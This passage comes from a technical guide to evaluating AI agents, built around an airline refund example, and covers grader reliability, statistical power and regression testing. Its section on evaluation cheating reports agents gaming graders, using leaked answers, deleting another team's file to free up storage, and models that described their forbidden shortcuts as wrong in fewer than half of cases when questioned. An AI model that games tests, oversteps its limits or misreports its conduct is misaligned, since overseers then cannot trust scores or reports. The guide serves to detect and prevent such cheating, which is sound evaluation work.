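| Code | Exact facts, such as database entries, tool calls and costs | Rejects a correct result in an unexpected form, and accepts anything that meets the letter of the check | The amount of a refund and the card that received it |
| Language model | The meaning of a conversation | May judge the same transcript differently on two occasions, or favour long or polished replies | Whether the agent explained a refusal correctly |
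| Person | The whole record, with knowledge of the job that nobody wrote down | Works slowly, tires, and may disagree with colleagues | Disputed cases, and checks on the other two graders |

Anthropic advises using code graders where possible, models where code can't do the job, and people sparingly, to validate the other graders. This makes sense given the costs, and engineers can usually find out why a code grader failed a trial. But code can strictly enforce the wrong requirement, as when CORE-Bench rejected "96.12". The Network warns that automation can also lead people to design tests around whatever a machine can easily score. For example, code can confirm that the agent sent an email about a refund, but not that the customer could understand it.

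### Combining several checks

Suppose a refund task has three checks: the agent must refund the right amount, verify the customer's identity, and explain the decision. Under binary scoring, a trial passes only if it passes all three. Under weighted scoring, each check passed earns points, and the trial passes if the total reaches a threshold. A team can also drop the threshold and average the points, which gives partial credit for incomplete work.

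Suppose the correct amount is worth 50 points, the explanation 30 and the identity check 20, and a run needs 75 to pass. In 100 trials, the current version does everything right 88 times and pays the wrong amount 12 times. The new version does everything right 84 times and skips the identity check 16 times.

| Scoring rule | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 88% | 84% |
| Weighted, threshold of 75 | 88% | 100% |
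| Average points | 94.0 | 96.8 |

The new version does worse than the old one under the first rule and better under the other two. A trial without an identity check still earns 80 points, so the weighted rule treats it as a full success. The airline would presumably not accept this, since a clear explanation doesn't make up for paying someone whose identity wasn't checked.

Partial credit is more useful while a team is improving an agent. Anthropic notes that an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but then fails to process the refund, is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. Binary scoring gives both a zero. A hybrid rule suits the airline's release decision best. It requires both the amount and the identity check to pass, and scores the explanation separately. The team has to choose the rule before it sees any results, because in this example the rule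 determines which agent wins.

### Grading the result or the route

Anthropic found that grading an agent against a fixed list of steps is too rigid, and its guide says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. For example, a grader for the refund task might require the agent to look up the booking, check the identity, read the fare rules and pay, in that order. That grader would fail an agent that read the fare rules before looking up the booking, even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

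Anthropic's own examples don't always follow this advice. Its example coding task requires the agent to use a particular editing tool, so an agent that made the same repair another way would fail. Anthropic says the example is meant to show the full range of graders, and that in practice coding evaluations mostly rely on tests and a scoring guide.

Some requirements, however, apply to the route the agent takes. Examples are the identity check and a ban on opening other passengers' bookings. A grader that looks only at the final records would miss a breach of that ban, because reading a record doesn't change it. The route also matters when a score is meant to show a skill. In one security benchmark run by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the grader looked for a particular effect on a server. Several models produced the effect without using the weakness the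 task was about, so their passes were weak evidence of the skill. Similarly, a research agent's correct statement may be a guess. Anthropic suggests checking that the sources the agent retrieved support its claims.

A grader can enforce ordering requirements without prescribing every step. The rule "no payment before a successful identity check" forbids the dangerous order and lets the agent do the other steps in any order. If nobody can say what harm a different order would do, the grader probably shouldn't require a particular one.

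### Checking a model grader against people

Evaluators need to test a model grader before relying on its verdicts. The Network recommends comparing the verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. For the airline, two senior clerks could each label 200 transcripts without seeing the model's verdicts, then settle their disagreements by a rule agreed beforehand.

Suppose the clerks pass 160 of the 200 trials and fail 40. The model passes 152 of the 160 good trials and fails 36 of the 40 bad ones, so it agrees with the clerks on 188 trials, or 94%. This sounds better than it is, because a grader that passed everything would agree 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, allows for this:

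κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The clerks pass 80% of the trials and the model passes 78%, so two graders passing trials at random at those rates would agree on 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22, or 66.8%, of trials. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.82. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of zero.

Kappa doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, which have different consequences. Sensitivity is the share of good trials that the grader passes, here 152 of 160, or 95%. Specificity is the share of bad trials that it fails, here 36 of 40, or 90%. A grader with low sensitivity makes a good agent look worse than it is, and one with low specificity passes bad work. Youden's J is the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a grader that does no better than chance, 1 for a perfect grader, and 0.85 for this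 one.

Real graders can do much worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded two smaller models' answers to mathematics and biology questions. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, and each grader was much better at judging one model's biology answers than the other's. Stronger graders would probably have done better, but a team can't assume that a grader that is reliable on one subject or one model's answers will be reliable on another.

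Anthropic suggests giving the grader a structured rubric (a scoring guide with explicit criteria for each mark) and using a separate model call to grade each quality. If a single call grades them all, a warm and apologetic reply might also raise the agent's mark for accuracy. Anthropic also recommends letting the grader answer "unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict. The airline should send conversations marked "unknown" to a clerk. If it drops them, the score will cover only the conversations that were easy to judge.

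The Network adds that evaluators can use several graders or rubrics and measure how well these agree, and should keep the graders' logs as well as the agent's. But agreement among graders is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because similar models may make the same mistakes.

### Correcting the score for grader error

Once the team knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Let *θ* be the true rate, *p* the share of trials the grader passes, *q*₁ its sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The trials it passes are the good ones it recognises plus the bad ones it lets through:

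*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* = *θ*(*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀), and therefore

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. If the airline's grader passes 80% of trials, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), which is 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%. In 1,000 trials, about 824 would be good and 176 bad, and the grader would have passed about 782 of the good ones and 18 of the bad ones.

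The error can also go the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader overstates the scores of weak systems and understates those of strong ones. The switch happens at a true score of (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁), which is 67% for the airline's grader.

An error of this size can change a release decision. If the airline requires a success rate of at least 82%, the agent fails on its raw score of 80% and narrowly passes after correction. A lenient grader can instead pass an agent that should fail. If the required rate is 90% and the agent's true rate is 86%, a grader with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 60% would report 0.99 × 86% + 0.40 × 14%, or about 91%.

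Grader error also makes two versions look more alike than they are. If the grader errs at the same rates on both, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.5, a real loss of six points would look like a loss of three, which the airline might accept.

The corrected figure is uncertain too, because the team has only estimated the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With 1,000 separate trials and the clerks' 200 labels, the interval around the airline's 82% is roughly 77% to 87%, so the team can't tell whether the agent meets an 82% bar. More trials would narrow the interval only a little unless the clerks also labelled more transcripts.

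The clerks' 200 labels alone would have given a margin of error of about five points either way, without any model grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and found that none was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than people could get by spending the same effort on grading directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A model grader doesn't make a small human sample much more informative, but it may still be worth having because it can run after every change and point to individual failures.

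Labelling one sample and reusing the correction for every version saves labour, but it is risky because it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for each version. Fiedler's results show what can happen when they differ. The figures are differences in accuracy between the two smaller models, in percentage points.

| Subject and grader | True difference | Raw scores | Corrected with one shared sample | Corrected with each model's own sample |
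|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, both graders favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error worse. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch. The last column uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels for each model and refines them with the grader's scores. In biology, this method put the right model ahead but made its lead about three times too large. Fiedler advises evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and to make a weaker claim when these figures are poor rather than pick the most favourable estimate.

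The airline should therefore have clerks label transcripts from both versions. Good agents produce few failures, so the team may want to add more failed transcripts to measure specificity well. It shouldn't pick them from trials the model grader has already marked as failures, because that would exaggerate how many failures the grader catches. It would be better to use failures from an older version of the agent, although they may be easier to spot.

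### When the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task

The correction assumes that grader errors are accidental, but an agent can also pass a test by exploiting a gap between what the test checks and what its designers wanted. Hamin and Edelman call this evaluation cheating and distinguish two forms. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it produces something that scores well but doesn't fulfil the purpose of the task. Neither definition requires intent to deceive, so an evaluator can apply both without judging what the model intended.

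CAISI used a language-model tool to search its old transcripts for both forms, and people confirmed each successful case. The tool may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | Form of cheating | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, security puzzles | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
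| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Several models exploited the same few CVE-Bench tasks, so repairing those tasks should prevent much of the exploitation. Unsuccessful attempts were far more common than successful ones. On Cybench, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the answer without solving the puzzle, and it never worked. Failed attempts are still worth recording, because a more capable model might succeed.

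CAISI published these figures in late 2025. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers newer models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Four of the rates below come from Gray Swan's own page, the 62.8% comes from Faisal, and the other three come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

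| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with CAISI's because Gray Swan's definition is broader and includes crossing a boundary to finish a job. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. The rates also don't predict how often a model would cheat on refunds. But the spread matters to anyone replacing a model. A grader with a loophole may work well for years with a model that rarely looks for loopholes, then fail as soon as the team switches to a model that does.

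Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to set the clear rules mentioned earlier, close loopholes in the tasks, and review transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help at scale. Asking the agent about its conduct is no substitute for reviewing the transcripts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of AI Security Institute tests took forbidden shortcuts. When questioned later, the models described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

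Task designers can also make cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one, without a person or a model having to notice. This gives a dependable count of how often agents take those shortcuts, but an agent that avoids them may still find one that nobody planted.

Catching a cheat may not stop other agents who see it from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A team that tests several agents together should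 therefore keep failed cheats out of any record the agents share, and shouldn't treat their trials as independent.

### Why someone has to read the transcripts

A score of 88% doesn't show whether the 12 failures are the agent's mistakes or the grader's. Anthropic says it doesn't take scores at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. It expects failures to seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. If the clerks keep finding that the grader failed work they would have accepted from a colleague, the grader needs repair.

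The Network recommends concentrating on failed runs and odd results, and sorting the failures into categories to reveal patterns. This is a good way to find a grader that is too strict, but it would miss most successful cheating, because the grader has marked those runs as passes. The airline should therefore also read a random sample of passes. A small sample can reveal a common fault, but even if 30 random passes are all sound, up to about 10% of all passes could still be false.

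The most informative transcripts for comparing two versions are those from tasks that one version passed and the other failed. The airline's first test had only 11 of these, which would take an afternoon to read. Readers shouldn't know which version produced which transcript, or their hopes for the new version may affect their judgement.

People can't read every transcript when there are thousands of trials, so a model has to do the first pass. That model needs checking against human labels, like any other grader. The AI Security Institute revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. It still treats its results as lower bounds. False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If 1 trial in 200 contains real cheating, and the monitor catches 95% of it but also flags 2% of honest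 trials, about four in five flags will be false. A person should therefore read the transcript of any flagged trial before its score is changed.

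## How many tasks and trials does a result need?

In the airline's first test, the new agent scored 91 out of 100 and the current one scored 88. Even with faultless tasks and graders, both scores depend partly on luck. A different 100 requests from the same support records would have been a little easier or harder, and an agent that handles a request correctly today may fail the same request tomorrow. A specification should set the number of tasks and the number of trials per task based on how much each kind of luck affects the scores.

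In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited 628 research papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

### Why the same agent gives different results

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Nothing changed between the ten runs, but the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. A team that ran each version once could easily mistake a gap of that size for progress.

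Small differences early in a trial can determine its outcome. In one example, two runs of the same model produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, the least random setting. Across the study, this setting didn't make scores steadier, and it lowered one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose that at its usual temperature a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero, it may always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation between trials then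 becomes variation between tasks, which repeating the test can't reduce.

### The variance of a score

Let *n* be the number of tasks and *K* the number of trials of each. The between-task variance, *B*, measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. The within-task variance, *W*, measures how much results vary when the agent repeats a task. For a task with success rate *p* it is *p*(1 − *p*), so it is zero if the agent always passes or always fails and largest, at 0.25, if it passes half the time. *W* is the average over all tasks. If the tasks are independent, then

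variance of the mean score = (*B* + *W* / *K*) / *n*.

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score the team observes and the score it would get from an endless supply of similar tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the observed score.

Suppose the airline has 200 tasks, with a between-task variance of 0.09 and a within-task variance of 0.07. These variances are consistent with an average success rate of 80%.

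| Design | Total trials | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 trial each | 200 | 2.8 |
| 200 tasks, 5 trials each | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 200 tasks, unlimited trials | Unlimited | 2.1 |
| 400 tasks, 1 trial each | 400 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 trial each | 1,000 | 1.3 |

Extra trials reduce only the *W* term, so they can't replace extra tasks. Running 400 tasks once gives a more precise score than running 200 tasks any number of times. The team can miss this if it treats five trials each of 200 tasks as 1,000 independent results, a common mistake that gives a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the correct 2.3.

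The team can estimate both variances from a pilot in which it runs each task several times. For a task that passes in a fraction *p* of its *K* trials, the within-task variance is *p*(1 − *p*) × *K* / (*K* − 1), and *W* is the average of these values across tasks. The variance of the tasks' observed success rates includes chance variation from the limited number of trials, so the team subtracts *W* / *K* from it to estimate *B*.

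### A score on this test, or on requests like these?

The formula assumes that the team wants to measure performance on requests in general, but sometimes a team only wants to measure performance on the tasks it has. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test items, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in the set.

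The choice of tasks adds no random error to benchmark accuracy, so *B* drops out of the formula. With five trials of each of the airline's 200 tasks, the score is the same for both measures, but the standard error is 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.3 for generalised accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

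The airline needs generalised accuracy for its release decision, because next month's customers won't send the same 200 requests. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a narrower question, such as whether last night's change to the instructions broke anything in the existing suite.

Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. The simplest version gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, and estimates how ability and difficulty together determine the odds of a correct answer. They tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to plain averages, but the confidence intervals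 were narrower. However, the method needs more assumptions, and evaluators can check only some of them.

The method also shows where the variation comes from. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. On the tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than others. On the arguments, scores varied less from question to question, but the models were less consistent on each one. If the airline's refund tasks behave like the tables, the failures are concentrated in particular requests, which the team can find and either fix or send to staff. If they behave like the arguments, almost any request might fail, and there is no obvious group to send to staff.

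### Small suites and related tasks

The usual confidence interval of two standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that suites with fewer than a few hundred tasks are too small for this. In their simulations with 100 tasks, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The failure is most obvious when an agent passes every task. The estimated variance is then zero, so 20 passes out of 20 give an interval of zero width at 100%, as if the agent were certain never to fail.

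Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the current agent's 88 out of 100, it runs from 80% to 93%, a range of 13 points in a test that was meant to settle a three-point difference.

Related tasks cause larger errors. Suppose the airline's 200 tasks consist of 20 fare rules, each with ten combinations of names, dates and amounts. If the agent misunderstands one rule, it probably fails all ten of its tasks, so the suite contains much less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

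1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of tasks in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten tasks per group and a *ρ* of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 200 tasks are then worth about 54 independent ones, and the standard error for one trial each rises from 2.8 points to 5.4.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which make this correction using the results themselves. The calculation compares the scores of every pair of tasks in the same group, and the standard error grows if both scores usually fall on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

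In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points for 100 problems drawn from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for 100 problems drawn from ten. Software tasks from the same project were much less alike than problems from the same template, but grouping still reduced precision. Forty SWE-bench tasks from two projects gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would.

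Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu found that 95% intervals from a resampling version of the method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. His remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier results. Data from ten earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. The airline can do the same with its current agent's results, but it would do better to write tasks for more fare rules, with fewer variations on each.

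### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

If the airline treats 88% and 91% as unrelated scores, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points. But both versions attempted the same 100 requests, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by averaging the differences on each request.

The new version passed seven tasks that the current version failed, failed four that the current version passed, and had the same result on the other 89. The average difference is still three points, but its standard error is now 3.3, and the 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to +9.5. That is narrower than before but still far too wide for a decision. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions disagree, leads to the same conclusion. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either version, a split at least as uneven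 as seven to four would occur 55% of the time.

Pairing helps to the extent that the two versions do poorly on the same tasks. Miller expects some overlap even between unrelated models and describes the gain as free. But a team can get this gain only if it keeps the result of every task, and many published comparisons report only averages.

### A power calculation

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. The team should calculate it before running the test, because a test with low power will probably be inconclusive whatever the truth is. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula for the number of independent tasks is then

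*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *W*₁ / *K* + *W*₂ / *K*) / *δ*².

Here *δ* is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the within-task variances of the two versions, and *ω*² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the versions. The 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% target and 0.84 from the 80% target.

In Miller's example, *ω*² is 1/9 and there is no within-task variance, so detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. He concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

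Suppose the airline's two versions have the variances given earlier and their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. Then *ω*² is 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.09, or 0.036. To detect a three-point difference with one trial per task, the airline needs 7.85 × (0.036 + 0.07 + 0.07) / 0.03², or about 1,535 tasks. With five trials per task, it needs about 559.

Extra trials are therefore much more useful in a comparison than in a single score, because pairing has already removed most of the between-task variance and most of what remains is within-task variance. The second design uses more trials (5,590 instead of 3,070, counting both versions) but 976 fewer tasks. At the airline's limit of 50 cents per trial, the extra trials cost at most $1,260. That is at most $1.29 for each task the team doesn't have to write, and few teams can write and check a task for that little.

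The formula also works in reverse. This table gives the smallest difference, in points, that the airline has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Tasks | 1 trial each | 5 trials each | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 500 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, a test like the airline's first one would have about an 11% chance of detecting a real three-point improvement. It would also exaggerate any improvement it detected, because only an observed gap of more than eight points would count as significant.

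Bjarnason and colleagues give smaller requirements. They estimate that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. But their calculation holds the 500 tasks fixed, so it applies to accuracy on those tasks. Given the airline's variances, the team could not reliably detect a two-point improvement on new requests with 500 tasks, however many times it ran them.

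The airline might decide that detecting a three-point difference is impractical. It can then use a less sensitive test and report that limit, or concentrate its tasks on the requests where a loss would matter most. It should not treat an inconclusive result as evidence that the versions are equal. Showing that a new version is no worse requires a non-inferiority test, in which the team sets the largest acceptable loss in advance.

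### When more tasks stop helping

The calculation so far compares two complete systems, so a team that wants to know which underlying model is better also has to allow for the choice of scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was at least 0.935 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability for models by at most about 0.10, and testing more scaffolds would help more.

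A broad claim also needs varied tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. An airline choosing a customer-service agent doesn't need that breadth, but a company choosing one model for all its departments might. Adding tasks also can't remove a single model grader's preference for particular systems, as Anand shows.

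### At least once, or every time?

An agent with a mean success rate of 75% might always handle three-quarters of requests and never handle the rest, or it might have a 75% chance of success on every request. Two measures distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed.

Pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a correct result and discard the others, such as programming with a good set of tests. Customer service does not allow such retries, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench for this kind of work.

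To estimate either measure, the team runs each task *K* times, where *K* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*K* − *c*, *k*) / C(*K*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*K*, *k*),

and the team averages them over all tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of five trials. There are ten ways to pick two of the five. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9, and three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3.

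Skipping the counting and treating the observed success rate of 0.6 as exact gives a pass@2 of 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, which is too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the counting formula for pass@k, shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. For pass^2, the shortcut gives 0.6², or 0.36, which is too high.

Applying the shortcut to the average over all tasks is worse. Suppose half the airline's tasks always pass and the other half pass 50% of the time. Pass^3 is 100% for the first half and 0.5³, or 12.5%, for the second, so it averages 56% over all tasks. Cubing the mean pass rate of 75% gives only 42%.

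Real agents show the same pattern more strongly. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in one scaffold. Raising that to the fifth power gives 0.5%, but its pass^5 was 15.5% because some tasks were reliably easy for it. Its pass@5 was 52.9%, so the outcome depended on the run for more than a third of the tasks.

More recent models still show large gaps between pass@3 and pass^3. On 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31%. On another 18 tasks, both scores were zero. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the scores are high, because an agent that fails every trial also has no gap.

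Each trial must be a separate attempt at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting the test cases that one submission passes as if they were independent attempts. In the airline example, the amount, the identity check and the explanation are three checks on one trial.

The mean, rather than pass^k, estimates how many customers the airline will fail, because most customers make a request only once. Pass^k measures how far the team can rely on the agent for a particular kind of request, and it can reveal a loss that barely changes the mean. For example, the current version might pass the Tuesday-to-Thursday flight change in all five trials and the new one in only four, which hardly affects a mean over 200 tasks. The team could count the tasks that stop passing every trial and those that start to, then compare the two counts with McNemar's test, as *On the Reliability of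 Computer Use Agents* (2026) does.

### Have more capable agents become more reliable?

The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. An earlier version, which Princeton University described to NIST, covered 14 models and reached the same conclusion. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They ran each task five times under identical conditions, then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as data formats. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

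Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of trials that a task passed. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes in four trials out of five scores 0.36. With so few trials, the measure slightly overstates consistency. A task with a true success rate of exactly 50% should score 0, but over five trials it would score 0.2 on average.

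The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to the changes in conditions, and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. It rose only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents handled tool failures well but often did worse when the same request was reworded. Their confidence came closer to their actual success rates, though on GAIA they got no better at telling which answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this may be because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

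So a higher score for the new model is weak evidence that it will treat the same request the same way twice. The study's results may not hold for AI agents in general, because it used one scaffold per benchmark and 26 tasks are very few. If the variances matched the airline's, five trials of each of 26 tasks would leave a standard error of 6.3 points. The slow overall trend is more trustworthy than the ranking of any two models because it rests on many models. The newest models came out after the study, so the airline would have to measure their consistency itself.

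Princeton University argues in its comment that NIST should treat repeated trials as a basic requirement, because they show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time, which allows a targeted repair, or different tasks on each run, which doesn't.

### Failures too rare to appear

The airline wants no unauthorised refunds. If the new version makes none in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an airline that pays 10,000 refunds a month would be making about 300 unauthorised ones. The 3% comes from the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *p*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 / *n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

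| Failure rate the team wants to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.5% or more | 598 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

With one failure in 598 trials, the upper bound rises to about 0.8%, and the team would need about 950 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 0.5%. The bound holds only if the grader catches every failure.

The trials must be independent, so repeating the same tasks can't replace running different ones. Suppose the team runs 100 tasks six times each and sees no unauthorised refund in 600 trials, but 2% of the requests customers send always lead the agent to pay the wrong person. The chance that a random set of 100 tasks contains no such request is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, and repeating the tasks doesn't reduce it. With 598 different requests, the chance is less than 1 in 100,000. For rare failures, the team should run as many different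 tasks as it can, even though repeated trials were the cheaper choice for comparing averages.

A rule that requires 598 clean trials can also reject a good agent. An agent whose true rate of unauthorised refunds is 0.1%, well below the airline's 0.5% limit, still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in the test. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2,700. The airline can run a longer test that tolerates a few failures, or keep the strict rule and accept that it will sometimes hold back an agent that was safe enough. It has to choose before the run, because switching to a longer test after a failure will look like an excuse to pass the agent.

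## When does a drop in performance count as a regression that blocks release?

Suppose the airline's current agent passes 98% of the routine tasks in its regression suite and the new version passes 97.5%. The half-point drop may be due to chance. Even if it is real, the airline might accept it if the new version costs less or handles difficult trips better. The specification has to state how large a drop the airline will accept, and how sure the team must be that the true drop is smaller.

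### Past failures and a frozen baseline

A regression suite contains tasks the agent has learned to pass and past failures the team has fixed. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) advises starting with one recent mistake and testing for the single action the agent got wrong, such as a coding agent's failure to run the tests before declaring a job done. If the airline's agent once paid a refund before finishing the identity check, the team would add that conversation to the suite and check the order of the two tool calls. When a narrow check like this fails, the team knows what to repair. But narrow checks cover only mistakes someone has already noticed, so the suite also needs tasks that run a whole request from start to finish.

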